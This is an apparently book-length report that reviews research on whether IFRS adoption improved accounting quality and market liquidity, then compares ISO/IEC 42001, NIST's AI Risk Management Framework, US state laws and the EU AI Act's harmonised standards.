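By 2008 thousands of companies had switched to IFRS, and researchers could compare their accounts and share prices before and after. Most studies found improvements. But other things changed at the same time, and many companies had their own reasons to report more openly, so much of the research is a debate about whether the standards caused the improvements.

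### Good standards and weak incentives

Ball, Robin and Wu (2003), in *Incentives versus standards*, studied Hong Kong, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. All four took their accounting standards from British, American or international sources. Accountants widely considered these standards better than the rules in countries like Germany, where accounting is part of a legal code. But managers and auditors in the four economies had weak incentives to report well. For instance, a family that owns most of a company can find out how the business is doing without reading the published accounts.

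The test was how promptly companies reported bad news. Suppose a factory loses half its value because its main customer goes bankrupt. The share price falls at once, but one company might report the loss that year while another spreads it over the next five. Companies in the four economies were no more prompt than companies in code-law countries, despite their standards.

Holthausen (2003), in *Testing the Relative Power of Accounting Standards Versus Incentives and Other Institutional Features*, agreed that the results fitted the view that incentives, enforcement and ownership matter as well as standards, but found the study's notion of "quality" problematic. Prompt reporting of losses is only one thing a reader might want from accounts. The sample of four economies was also small, and they differed from Germany or France in many ways besides their managers' incentives.

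Companies that chose international standards voluntarily seemed to produce better accounts. Barth, Landsman and Lang (2008), in *International Accounting Standards and Accounting Quality*, matched such companies from 21 countries with similar ones that used national rules other than US GAAP. The companies on international standards generally reported losses sooner, and their figures were more closely related to share prices. They also showed less earnings management, such as building up unneeded provisions in good years.

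These companies chose to switch, which weakens the evidence. A company that wants foreign investors has reason both to adopt international standards and to report more carefully under any standards. Barth and colleagues designed their tests to reduce this problem, but acknowledged that changes in incentives or the economy might still explain the results.

*Adopting a Label* (Daske, Hail and colleagues, 2013) tested this possibility by dividing adopters into two groups. "Serious" adopters switched as part of a wider effort to be more open, while "label" adopters changed the name of their standards and little else. The study measured liquidity, which is how easily and cheaply investors can trade a share, and the cost of capital, which is the return investors demand for holding it. On average, voluntary adoption often changed neither. Serious adopters improved on both measures, while label adopters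 improved on neither, and the results were similar when adoption became compulsory. The split is an estimate, because researchers cannot observe seriousness directly. But both groups adopted the same standards, so the text of the standards does not easily explain the difference between them.

### Did the figures become comparable?

Investors had hoped above all to compare companies across borders. In *Are International Accounting Standards-Based and US GAAP-Based Accounting Amounts Comparable?*, Barth, Landsman and colleagues (2010) compared how accounting figures related to share prices at foreign and American companies, to see in effect whether an investor could read both sets of figures in much the same way. Foreign companies' figures were more comparable with American ones after the switch to IFRS than under their old national rules. Comparability was higher for companies that had to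 switch, for years after 2005, and for companies in common-law countries.

The abstract of the published version, *Are IFRS-Based and US GAAP-Based Accounting Amounts Comparable?*, adds that comparability was greater in countries with strong enforcement, and that significant differences remained. The paper is probably the best evidence that common rules achieved part of what their supporters promised. But its method relies on share prices, so it cannot fully separate a change in the accounts from a change in how investors valued companies.

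Reconciliations are a more direct check because they give the same company's profit under both sets of rules. *The European-U.S. "GAAP Gap"* covers 75 EU companies listed in the United States. The average gap between their IFRS and US GAAP figures for both profit and equity narrowed from 2004 to 2006, although the profit gap was still significant. The largest adjustments were for pensions and goodwill, two topics on which the boards were supposed to be converging.

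After the SEC dropped the reconciliation in 2007, researchers could test whether its loss mattered to investors. Kim, Li and Li (2012), in *Does eliminating the Form 20-F reconciliation ... have capital market consequences?*, compared 78 foreign companies that used IFRS with 162 that were also listed in the United States but did not use IFRS. If the reconciliation had contained valuable information, investors without it should have become warier of trading with better-informed people, and shares in the 78 companies should have become harder to trade.

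They found no such effect, even among companies whose profits had differed most under the two sets of rules. None of the 78 companies kept publishing a reconciliation voluntarily, and they did not issue more press releases to make up for it.

Kim and colleagues suggest that investors may have considered IFRS and US GAAP about equally good, or may have thought that a company's incentives mattered more than either set of standards. The test may also have been too weak to detect a small loss, because it covered only 78 companies for one year before and one year after the change, and the second year overlapped with the financial crisis. The study could not address the CFA Institute's main worry, that the boards would have less reason to converge, because that harm would take years to appear.

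Earlier studies disagreed about whether investors used the reconciliation. Some found unusual trading when companies filed their American annual report, the Form 20-F, and others did not. The response may have been weak partly because companies had up to six months to file the form and had usually announced their results at home by then.

A later paper, Kim, Pinto and Sul's *The impact of SEC reporting changes on information acquisition and market dynamics*, finds that after the change, investors obtained fewer of the 20-F reports that came out long after the home announcement. The reconciliation was probably one reason some investors had opened those reports. This is compatible with the 2012 result, because a few investors can use a document without its loss visibly affecting the market.

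### Why countries adopted at the same time

Many countries gave up their own accounting rules within a few years, which is surprising if differences in those rules reflect lasting differences in law and finance. Ramanna and Sletten (2014), in *Network Effects in Countries' Adoption of IFRS*, found that countries switched partly because IFRS becomes more useful to a country as more of its economic partners use it.

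Suppose a country values the fit of its own standards at 30, and each percentage point of its foreign business that is with IFRS countries adds 0.5 to the value of adopting IFRS. It will adopt once that share passes 60%. If the EU accounts for half of its foreign business, the EU's adoption makes switching worth 25, which is not enough. If a neighbour with another 15% then adopts, the value rises to 32.5 and the country switches. A smaller country that values its own standards at 20 would have followed the EU immediately.

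Ramanna and Sletten report that smaller countries responded more strongly to network benefits, the gains from using the same standards as other countries, and that economic ties with the EU were an especially important source of these benefits. Their earlier paper, *Why do countries adopt International Financial Reporting Standards?* (2009), covered 102 countries outside the EU and found that a country was more likely to adopt the standards if others in its region had. More powerful countries were less likely to adopt them, perhaps because they were less willing to give an international body control of their rules. Neighbours resemble each other in many ways, so the regional pattern does not prove that one country's choice caused another's. But if network effects are strong, a standard can spread even if it is no better than the rules it replaces.

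They also help explain why IFRS kept spreading even though the SEC did not adopt it. George Mason University's *Does the world need a 'universal language' of accounting?* describes a study by Jiang, Koo and Wang, who found that the share of companies outside North America using IFRS rose from 53.3% in 2011 to 76.7% in 2022. Using comparisons by KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers, they also concluded that IFRS and US GAAP differed most before 2012. Standards can become more alike overall while a few important new differences appear, as happened with loan losses. Koo thinks two good sets of standards may be better than one, because a single worldwide set might cause more conflict over who controls it.

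This rush to adopt was a serious problem for researchers. To measure the effects of IFRS, they needed similar companies that had not adopted it, and by 2006 few were left in Europe.

### Cheaper trading, but for what reason?

The most closely studied effect is on the cost of trading. If a dealer buys a share at 99 and sells it at 100, an investor who buys and immediately sells loses about 1%. The gap between the two prices, called the bid-ask spread, tends to widen when dealers fear that other traders know more than they do. Better accounts should reduce that fear and narrow the spread.

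*Mandatory IFRS Reporting Around the World* (Daske, Hail and colleagues, 2008) used data for 2001 to 2005 to compare more than 3,100 companies in 26 countries that had to adopt IFRS with companies that had not yet switched. Bid-ask spreads fell by 6% relative to their earlier median, and a broader measure of trading costs fell by 3%. The cost of capital rose in the year of adoption. It fell, by about a quarter of a percentage point, only when the researchers measured the change a year earlier because investors might have anticipated the switch.

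The gains appeared only in countries with fairly strict enforcement and strong incentives for companies to be open. They were largest for companies that had been using IFRS voluntarily for years. This is puzzling, because these companies' shares became easier to trade even though their accounting rules hardly changed when IFRS became compulsory.

Daske and colleagues tested whether these companies benefited because their competitors' accounts had become comparable with theirs, and found no statistical support for it. The other explanation was that something besides the standards had changed. When they examined the data month by month, which should separate IFRS from other reforms more cleanly, the gains were considerably smaller. They warned against attributing the results solely, or even primarily, to IFRS.

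Other reforms could also explain these effects. Between 2004 and 2008 the EU also brought in new laws on insider trading, takeovers, share offerings, investment services and company disclosure. The regulation that mandated IFRS also required member states to enforce it properly, so some of them created or strengthened their enforcement bodies at the same time. Leuz (2015) argued in a presentation that "piling up" research does not solve this problem. If twenty studies all compare Europe before and after 2005, they all mix the effects of IFRS with those of the same other reforms.

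### Separating standards from enforcement

Christensen, Hail and Leuz (2013), in *Mandatory IFRS Reporting and Changes in Enforcement*, made the most careful attempt to separate the effects of adopting IFRS from those of tighter enforcement. They collected quarterly data for 2001 to 2009 from 56 countries, 35 of which had adopted IFRS. They also asked PricewaterhouseCoopers accountants and securities regulators when each country had substantially tightened its enforcement of accounting rules.

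Five European countries strengthened their enforcement of accounting standards as they adopted IFRS: Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the UK. The change was often large. Finland had not previously checked whether companies followed accounting standards. Germany's new panel examined about 130 companies in each of its first two years and found errors in roughly a third of them.

To rule out unrelated reforms, the researchers used the fact that companies end their financial years at different times. A German company whose year ends in December publishes its first IFRS accounts early in 2006, while one whose year ends in June publishes them in the second half of 2006. A new insider-trading law affects both on the same day. Suppose that, early in 2006, the first company's spread falls from 1.00% to 0.80% and the second's from 1.00% to 0.95%. The law and other common causes can explain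 a fall of 0.05 percentage points at both companies, and the first company's further fall of 0.15 points is probably due to the change in financial reporting.

The EU-wide gains still appeared in this test, so the other new laws probably did not cause them. But the test could not separate the effect of the standards from the effect of enforcement in the five countries, because the new checks there began with the first IFRS accounts. Christensen and colleagues had to compare countries to separate the two.

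Liquidity improved by 18–23% in the five countries, but showed no clear improvement in the rest of the EU or outside it. Having better regulators to make sure companies applied IFRS properly does not seem to explain the difference. Australia, whose enforcement had long resembled the UK's, adopted IFRS without tightening enforcement and saw no significant gain. Other EU countries with strong regulators mostly showed none either. The one exception came in the strictest version of the test, and the researchers thought it might reflect gradual reforms in countries such as Denmark.

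Companies that had already adopted IFRS voluntarily also saw their liquidity improve when IFRS became compulsory, but only in the five countries, and by about as much as companies that were switching for the first time. This largely solves the puzzle from 2008, because the voluntary adopters had much the same standards as before but faced stricter checks.

Finally, some countries tightened enforcement at a different time from adopting IFRS, and Japan did so without adopting it at all.

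| | No switch to IFRS at that time | Switch to IFRS at that time |
|---|---|---|
| **Enforcement not tightened** | Comparison group | No clear gain in liquidity |
| **Enforcement tightened** | Gain of 16% in countries that adopted IFRS at another time, and 15% in Japan | Gain of 24% in the five European countries |

The difference between 16% and 24% could be due to chance. Christensen and colleagues concluded that the change of standards was unlikely to be an important cause of the gains in liquidity.

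Investors in the average company in the five countries together saved between $350,000 and $1.5 million a year in trading costs. But the researchers did not count what IFRS or stricter enforcement cost. They also used some judgement in deciding which reforms were "substantive", and countries that tightened enforcement may have made other changes too, as Germany did when it tightened its audit rules in 2005. The researchers therefore did not claim to have proved that enforcement caused the savings.

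### What remains in dispute

Barth and Israeli (2013) discussed the study in a paper published alongside it, *Disentangling mandatory IFRS reporting and changes in enforcement*, and read the same evidence as suggesting that both the standards and their enforcement mattered. In a simplified version of the model, Christensen and colleagues found that IFRS and stricter enforcement together narrowed spreads by more than the sum of their separate effects, but the extra gain was not statistically significant on their broader measure of liquidity. IFRS may therefore have made enforcement more effective, even if it achieved little alone.

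*The Liquidity Effects of IFRS Adoption*, a working paper by Bonsall, Muller and Yu (August 2024), posed a more direct challenge. They first repeated the 2013 analysis with its original method and got much the same results. But that method allowed a company that adopted IFRS early in 2006 to serve as a comparison for one that adopted later. If the early adopter's liquidity was still improving, the later adopter's gain would look too small. Bonsall, Muller and Yu instead compared only the earliest adopters with companies that had not yet switched, over six quarters in 2005 and 2006.

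The two studies share a combined measure of liquidity, though they calculate one component differently.

| Companies that had to adopt IFRS | Christensen and colleagues | Bonsall and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| In the five countries that tightened enforcement | Gain of 18–23% | Gain of 18% |
| In other EU countries | No clear gain | Gain of 11% |
| Outside the EU | No clear gain | No clear gain |

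The gains were largest for companies whose shares had been hardest to trade. A separate measure of trading costs improved by about 9% even in EU countries that had weaker regulators and had not tightened enforcement. Bonsall and colleagues consider this their best evidence that the standards themselves helped, because gradual improvements in enforcement were less likely there.

Their criticism of the older method is sound, but their own results call for some caution. They found that trading costs fell by 24% on average, compared with about 3% in the 2008 study, a suspiciously large difference. The study period includes only three quarters after adoption. If the text of the standards produced the gains, companies outside the EU should also have gained. They did not in the main analysis, although the researchers did find gains there with a less strict method that kept more companies in the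 sample.

Both studies found the largest gains where countries tightened enforcement. They disagree only about whether common standards produced a smaller gain or none where enforcement stayed the same. Neither result contradicts the finding that IFRS made companies' figures more comparable, since comparable figures need not make shares cheaper to trade. The evidence on incentives has been consistent since 2003, but it relies on researchers' estimates of what managers wanted. The claim that stricter enforcement helps even without IFRS depends heavily on one country, Japan.

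## ISO and NIST frameworks for AI and the maps between them, 2017–2026

The two best-known general frameworks for managing AI risks differ on outside checks, which were important in the history of accounting. Private auditors certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard, but NIST's AI Risk Management Framework has no system of audits or certificates. Neither document sets a level of safety that an AI system must reach.

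### How SC 42 reaches agreement

SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI created in 2017, has working groups on subjects such as terminology, data and trustworthiness. National standards bodies nominate experts to these groups. The experts write a draft, the national bodies comment on it, and then each country has one vote. To pass the main vote, a draft needs the support of at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against. If only participating members vote, with 22 in favour and eight against, the draft meets the first requirement with 73% but fails the second with 27%, and the committee has to revise it.

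This procedure is closer to the old IASC's than to the IASB's, because national bodies decide and a minority can block a text. The IASC won agreement by permitting several treatments of the same transaction. ISO/IEC 42001 permits even more variety, since each organisation chooses its own safeguards and limits on acceptable risk. This variety comes partly from compromise between countries and partly from a flexible design that ISO had already used for its quality and information security standards, which have to suit a hospital as well as a software company.

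| Standard | Published | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989 | July 2022 | Definitions of AI terms |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | February 2023 | Guidance on AI risks, adapted from ISO's general standard on risk management |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | December 2023 | Requirements for how an organisation manages AI |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | May 2025 | Guidance on assessing how an AI system affects people and society |
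| ISO/IEC 42006 | July 2025 | Requirements for the bodies that certify companies against 42001 |

Of these, only ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard an AI company can be certified against. The documents on risk and impact assessment are guidance, so a company can follow them in part. ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements to ISO's general rules for certifiers, such as what auditors must know about AI. It came out 19 months after 42001, and by then certifiers had certified Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic under the general rules.

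### An ISO/IEC 42001 audit

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to control its work on AI. The developer of a medical chatbot, for example, could seek a certificate under the standard.

A company seeking certification first defines the scope, the part of its business that the management system covers. It may include its chatbot and leave out a product that reads X-rays. The certificate states the scope, so a careful customer can notice what is missing.

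To assess its risks, the company then sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, lists what could go wrong, and estimates how likely and how serious each event would be. It might judge that the chatbot will rarely recommend a dangerous dose but that the harm would be severe if it did. The company must also do an impact assessment, which considers the consequences for patients and society as well as for the company. ISO/IEC 42005 explains how to do one, but the company does not have to use it.

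To reduce these risks, the company selects safeguards, called controls. An annex lists 38, on matters such as data quality, event logs and telling users about incidents. The company can leave some out, but it must compare its choices with the list and write a statement of applicability, which gives a reason for including or excluding each control. One control requires it to document how it tests the system and the criteria for using those tests. The standard does not set a pass mark, so the company might decide to release a new version only if at most five of its answers to 1,000 set questions recommend a dangerous dose.

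Once the company has audited itself and its managers have reviewed the results, the certifier's auditors begin a two-stage audit. They first read the documents to judge whether the company is ready. They then interview staff and check a sample of records for evidence that they follow the procedures. If the latest version gave four dangerous answers, and the company recorded the test, the result and a manager's approval, it has kept to its own limit and the auditors have no reason to object. If the version gave eight and the company released it without explanation, the auditors record a nonconformity, or failure to meet a requirement. The company must correct a major nonconformity before it can receive a certificate, but for a minor one it needs only an acceptable plan to correct it.

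The certificate lasts for three years, and the auditors return at least once a year.

The auditors never have to question the chatbot themselves. They can ask how the company chose its limit of five, but the standard sets no limit for them to enforce. A competitor that allows no dangerous answers in 10,000 questions receives the same certificate. Developers can also release several models between annual audits, and the auditors check only how the company handled a sample of them. The EU's AI Act sets requirements for each product, which is one reason a 42001 certificate does not satisfy it.

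The certificate still has some value, because a company that has to keep records and show them to an outsider is more likely to notice that it released a version without testing it. The accounting evidence also favours outside checks. But an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor mostly compares a company's conduct with the company's own plans, whereas accounting enforcers compare a company's figures with rules that apply to every company. Germany's enforcement panel could identify errors because accounting standards stated the right treatment.

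### What the certificates cover

Lists of certified companies, such as CEPA's, can mislead because the certificates have different scopes. Amazon's first certificate, which it announced in November 2024, covered Bedrock, which gives customers access to models from several developers, and three other services: an office assistant, a tool that extracts text from documents and a tool that transcribes speech. IBM's certificate covers the management system for its Granite models. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that Schellman, an American certifier, had certified its AI management system.

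An American accreditor had already approved Schellman when the British Standards Institution became the first certifier accredited under the UK's scheme in January 2026. British buyers can now choose a certifier whose competence their own national accreditor has checked.

Even a buyer who reads the certificate cannot tell how strict the company is. The statement of applicability lists the controls the company left out, and its internal documents set its limits on risk, but the standard does not require the company to publish either.

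### NIST's framework

NIST released its framework on 26 January 2023, after several public drafts and workshops, according to the agency's main page on it, *AI Risk Management Framework*. The framework is free to read and use, whereas ISO sells its standard. NIST's framework divides AI risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage.

For the medical chatbot, "govern" means setting policies and deciding who is responsible for its safety. To "map" the risks, the developer describes who will use the chatbot and why, and what could go wrong, such as a parent asking about a child's dose and receiving an adult's. To "measure" the risks, the developer tests for them and tracks the results. To "manage" them, the developer decides whether the chatbot is safe enough to release, which faults to fix first and how to withdraw it if necessary. Governing continues throughout, and the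 developer repeats the other three as the system or its use changes.

NIST divides the functions into 72 more specific outcomes. One of them, Measure 2.6, is that the developer has demonstrated that the system is safe, that the remaining risk is within the organisation's tolerance and that the system can fail safely. This is more demanding about safety than the testing control in ISO/IEC 42001. But NIST lets each organisation set its own tolerance, and although ISO's scheme has an auditor, nobody checks whether a company that says it follows NIST's framework has achieved the outcome.

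Profiles adapt the framework to a particular technology or industry. The best-known, published in July 2024, covers generative AI. It describes 12 risks, including false statements that a model presents with confidence and help with making chemical or biological weapons, and suggests more than 200 actions to manage them. It is more specific than ISO/IEC 42001 about the dangers of the most capable models, but neither document sets a pass mark.

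### What a crosswalk carries over

A company that has done the work for either the NIST or the ISO framework would like to reuse it for the other. NIST publishes crosswalks from its framework to several other documents, including ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894. The frameworks started with similar vocabulary because NIST adapted its definition of an AI system from ISO/IEC 22989 and an OECD recommendation.

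Requirements are harder to match than definitions. The nearest counterpart to Measure 2.6 among the ISO/IEC 42001 controls is probably the one on testing.

| | NIST's Measure 2.6 | ISO/IEC 42001's control on testing | How they relate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Evaluate the system regularly for safety risks | Document how the organisation tests the system | They overlap, and one set of test records could serve both |
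| Limit | Keep the remaining risk within the organisation's tolerance | Specify criteria for using the tests | They only resemble each other, because the ISO criteria need not concern safety |
| Failure | Show that the system can fail safely | No mention | A company that meets only the ISO control may not have done this |
| Outside check | None | An auditor samples the records, if the company seeks a certificate | A company that follows only NIST's framework has no such check |

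Suppose a patient asks the chatbot about a drug that regulators approved after its training ended. To fail safely, the chatbot should refer the patient to a pharmacist instead of guessing a dose. A company could meet the ISO control with a set of 1,000 questions that never mentions a new drug. Readers would not learn about this gap from a crosswalk that only put the two clause numbers side by side. Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan described the same weakness in cybersecurity crosswalks.

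Singapore and Japan have also worked with NIST on crosswalks. Singapore's October 2023 crosswalk links NIST's framework to AI Verify, which combines questions about a company's procedures with software that tests certain kinds of models for properties such as fairness. A company can reuse many of its answers about procedures, but its test results are harder to transfer because NIST's framework does not prescribe particular tests.

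Japan's AI Safety Institute published two crosswalks in 2024 between NIST's framework and Japan's guidelines for businesses, one comparing terms and the other comparing recommended practices. The Japanese guidelines have ten principles, two of which, fair competition and innovation, are not among the seven characteristics of trustworthy AI in NIST's framework. These differences are small, and a crosswalk can deal with them with little effort. But neither Singapore nor Japan agreed with the United States to accept compliance with the other side's framework, so the crosswalks only save companies some reading and paperwork.

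### NIST's changes in 2025 and 2026

A crosswalk between two frameworks goes out of date when either framework is revised. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from the *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023). A notice in the framework's online edition lists these instructions and describes a revision as in progress. The notice was still there in August 2026, and NIST does not seem to have published a draft of the revision.

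The revision will affect at least one of the framework's 19 categories, the one on diversity and inclusion in managing AI risks. Any crosswalk that pairs this category with an ISO clause will then need correcting, even though SC 42 has changed nothing. The two versions of accounting's common revenue standard diverged in a similar way, but FASB was responding to companies' complaints, while NIST has political instructions from the White House. ISO/IEC 42001 is harder for any one government to alter, because changes need the votes of many national bodies.

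NIST's other recent work extends the framework or deals with subjects the framework barely covers. In April 2026 NIST released a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) includes both ordinary computer networks and the industrial control systems that run physical equipment. A concept note comes before a draft, so the operator of a power station has no new practices to apply yet.

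In February 2026, NIST started a separate programme for AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions on their own. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists three areas of work: industry-led standards and American leadership in international standards bodies; open-source protocols; and research on agents' security and identity. Identity matters because a bank that receives an instruction from an agent needs to know whose agent it is and what the owner has allowed it to do. In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued a NIST series on these questions.

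NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* is meant to help agents work together smoothly while "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier". These aims may conflict, because agents from different countries can work together only if their developers use compatible protocols, and foreign governments have less reason to support a protocol whose stated purpose includes American dominance. The EU accepted IFRS partly because no single country's authorities wrote it.

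NIST has also done more on testing, which ISO/IEC 42001 leaves to companies. In July 2026 it introduced a platform that uses exclusive data to grade models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). It then asked for comments by 6 October on TEVV-Athlon, a framework for evaluating AI systems.

On 24 November it published a draft on measuring uplift, or how much better people perform a task with an AI system than without it. If 10% of novices complete a difficult laboratory procedure using only a search engine and 25% complete it with a model's help, the uplift is 15 percentage points. The result depends on who takes part, how long they have and what the comparison group may use, so two laboratories can get different figures for the same model. NIST is accepting comments on the draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), until 22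 February 2027. A shared method would help outsiders compare models more than another crosswalk between management frameworks would, if developers used it and published their results.

In October 2026, NIST and two American security agencies, the NSA and CISA, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while organisations train or test AI agents.

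### A change of name

The "SI" in the title of the uplift draft stands for "super intelligence". On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence". NIST said the next day that it was updating its communications. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

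NIST now uses "superintelligence" for systems that already exist. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) points out that outside the government the term typically means a hypothetical intellect that exceeds human abilities. NIST's draft terminology for attacks on machine learning, released on 9 November (NIST, 2026), refers to "SI systems", while SC 42's vocabulary still defines an "AI system".

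The new name does not by itself change what any framework requires. Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that the order leaves existing legal definitions alone for now, but creates a terminology problem for companies' governance programmes. The frameworks can still require the same thing in different words, but a foreign company that reads a requirement for "SI systems" has to work out whether it applies to an ordinary chatbot, which was clear when NIST and SC 42 used the same term.

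### Legal credit in Colorado and Texas

State laws on the most capable models rely mainly on the developers' own safety frameworks. Broader AI laws in Colorado and Texas instead offered companies some legal protection for following frameworks like NIST's.

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 went furthest, giving a company a defence if it discovered and corrected a violation in one of several ways, such as through an internal review, and otherwise complied with a suitable framework. The wording that IRMI, an insurance publisher, reproduces names NIST's framework "and" ISO/IEC 42001, so a company relying on these frameworks apparently had to comply with both. That would have given companies a strong reason to use the crosswalk between them.

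On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement. Baker McKenzie's *Colorado Legislature Approves Comprehensive Rewrite of State AI Law* (2026) reports that it drops the defences based on risk frameworks, along with compulsory impact assessments and developers' risk-management programmes. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) mentions neither NIST nor ISO. It focuses on people affected by important decisions that companies make with the help of automated systems. For example, a bank that uses such a system and refuses someone a loan must explain the system's role within 30 days and, where commercially reasonable, offer a human review. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Once it does, a company that bought a 42001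 certificate to qualify for Colorado's defence won't be able to use it for that purpose.

Texas still gives companies limited legal credit for following an AI risk management framework. Its law, in force since 1 January 2026, prohibits certain uses of AI, such as developing a system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. Penalties run from $80,000 to $200,000 for each violation that a company cannot correct. Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025) bars courts from finding a company liable if it discovers the violation through an internal review and substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's generative AI profile or with "another nationally or internationally recognized risk management framework". The law does not name ISO/IEC 42001, though a company could reasonably argue that the standard qualifies.

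The company must also have discovered the violation itself, so a certificate alone would not be enough. If it discovered the violation through its own testing or a user's complaint, it has a defence without following any framework. Credit for following a framework is even less useful where the law prohibits only intentional conduct, because a company usually knows what it intended without an internal review.

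Texas law refers to the latest version of NIST's profile, so the state accepts future changes to it without a vote. The EU, by contrast, endorses each new IFRS standard separately. If NIST removed a risk from the profile on the White House's instructions, a company in Texas could ignore that risk and still qualify for the defence. If NIST changed the profile's title to include "super intelligence", a defendant might first have to persuade a court that the renamed profile was the latest version of the document the statute names.

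## Europe's own standards for the AI Act, 2021–2026

In Texas, a company that the state accuses of breaking the law can cite NIST's framework in its defence. Standards carry more legal weight under the EU's AI Act, because a company that follows the right one counts as complying from the start. The EU did not accept ISO/IEC 42001 for this purpose and asked CEN and CENELEC to write new standards. The first appeared in July 2026, more than three years after the request, and in the same month the EU postponed the duties that the standards were supposed to explain.

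### From legal duty to presumption of conformity

The Act's most detailed requirements apply to high-risk systems, which could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as ranking job applicants, or because it is part of a product, such as a medical device, that needs a safety check under another EU law.

The Act states these requirements in general terms. For example, it requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" but does not specify whether a company's software may wrongly reject 2% of qualified applicants. The EU has written product laws this way since 1985 and left the technical detail to standards, as the European Commission explained in a reply to the European Ombudsman.

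The Commission first sends the standards bodies a formal request identifying the legal requirements the standards should cover. For the AI Act, it asked for standards in ten areas: risk management, data, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. Experts appointed by national standards bodies then write the drafts in JTC 21, the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC. The Commission's seven observers explain the law and point out problems early, but cannot vote.

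When a draft is ready, the national bodies of 34 countries collect comments on it and later vote. If they approve the standard, each must adopt it unchanged as a national standard. Seven of the countries, including the UK and Turkey, are outside the EU, so their national bodies adopt the text even though the AI Act is not law there.

The Commission then assesses the standard against the Act and its own request. Its checklist includes whether the text leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether someone else could reproduce the tests. If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal. As with IFRS, a private body's text has no effect in EU law until the Commission accepts it. But if CEN and CENELEC deliver nothing, or a poor standard, the Commission can write its own rules, called common specifications, a power it lacks over IFRS.

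Citation creates the presumption of conformity. When an authority suspects that a company's hiring software keeps inadequate records, the company has to show that its record-keeping meets the Act if it devised its own method, but if it followed a cited standard, the authority has to show that the software breaks the Act anyway. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models gives developers no such presumption. If the European Parliament or a member state formally objects to a cited standard, the Commission can keep, restrict or withdraw the citation, and withdrawal ends the presumption.

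### Why the international standards did not fit

JTC 21 could draw on existing international standards. Under the Vienna Agreement between CEN and ISO, one body can lead the drafting of a standard and both can adopt the result. CENELEC and IEC have a similar agreement. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) counted 15 published standards in JTC 21's programme, some of them adopted from ISO/IEC, and 25 projects still under way. But an adopted ISO/IEC text gives a presumption of conformity only if it covers the Act's requirements and the Commission cites it.

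The Commission's in-house research service, the Joint Research Centre, concluded in 2024 that the existing international standards would not be enough. Its main objection, in *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, was that they tend to protect the objectives of the organisation using AI, while the Act protects the people the AI affects.

Suppose hiring software marks down people who have taken a career break, so 300 qualified applicants a year lose interviews. The developer expects complaints to cost it €60,000 a year and a redesign to cost €400,000. If it judges the risk by its own objectives, it may keep the software as it is. Under the AI Act, it must consider the harm to the applicants and reduce the risk through better design as far as technically feasible, even if the redesign costs more than the complaints.

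This contrast is slightly overstated for ISO/IEC 42001, which would require the company to consider the 300 applicants in its impact assessment. But the company could still record the harm, accept it under its own criteria and keep its certificate.

The JRC's other main objection was that the international texts cover how an organisation is run, whereas the Act regulates products. The JRC also pointed out that documents containing only guidance cannot support a presumption of conformity, because they set no requirements for a company to comply with. This excludes ISO/IEC 23894, the international guidance on AI risks.

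The Commission separately examined whether ISO/IEC 42001 could satisfy Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. (A provider is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it under its own name.) It found "foundational differences in the understanding of the concept of 'risk'" and in the purpose of the management systems described in the standard and the Act, and ruled the standard unsuitable.

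The JRC thought ISO/IEC's work on transparency could be a solid foundation and that some security controls in the ISO/IEC 27000 family would apply to AI, so it did not want Europe to replace all the international standards. The European standards therefore diverge from the international ones mostly on risk, data and quality management, where a rule's purpose affects its content.

The European standards will not always set a pass mark either. The JRC accepted that they might not be able to prescribe an accuracy measure and a threshold for every kind of system, so it wanted them to prescribe how a company chooses its own. For example, a company that tolerated 2% wrongful rejections would have to show that this limit was appropriate to the risk. This is stricter than ISO/IEC 42001, but two companies could still justify different limits, and a customer comparing the companies would have to examine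 their reasons.

### The delays

CEN and CENELEC created JTC 21 two months after the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The Commission asked them to write the standards in May 2023, while the Parliament and the member states were still negotiating the law. Starting early was meant to save time, but it left the experts writing detailed rules for a law that could still change.

When the Act entered into force in August 2024, work on the standards was behind schedule. The JRC reported that the experts often struggled to agree on which new standards to write and what each should cover. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found basic problems with how detailed the requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and what each one covered. Companies were supposed to be using the standards by August 2026.

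In June 2025 the Commission replaced its 2023 request for standards with one that matched the final Act. It told the Ombudsman that it was concerned about the delay and had urged CEN and CENELEC to act. If the standards came too late, it might issue guidance to fill the gaps, but it did not plan to write common specifications. That caution is understandable, because the Commission would have had to do quickly what experts had not yet achieved in several hundred pages of drafts, and its own text would have competed with the standards it had requested.

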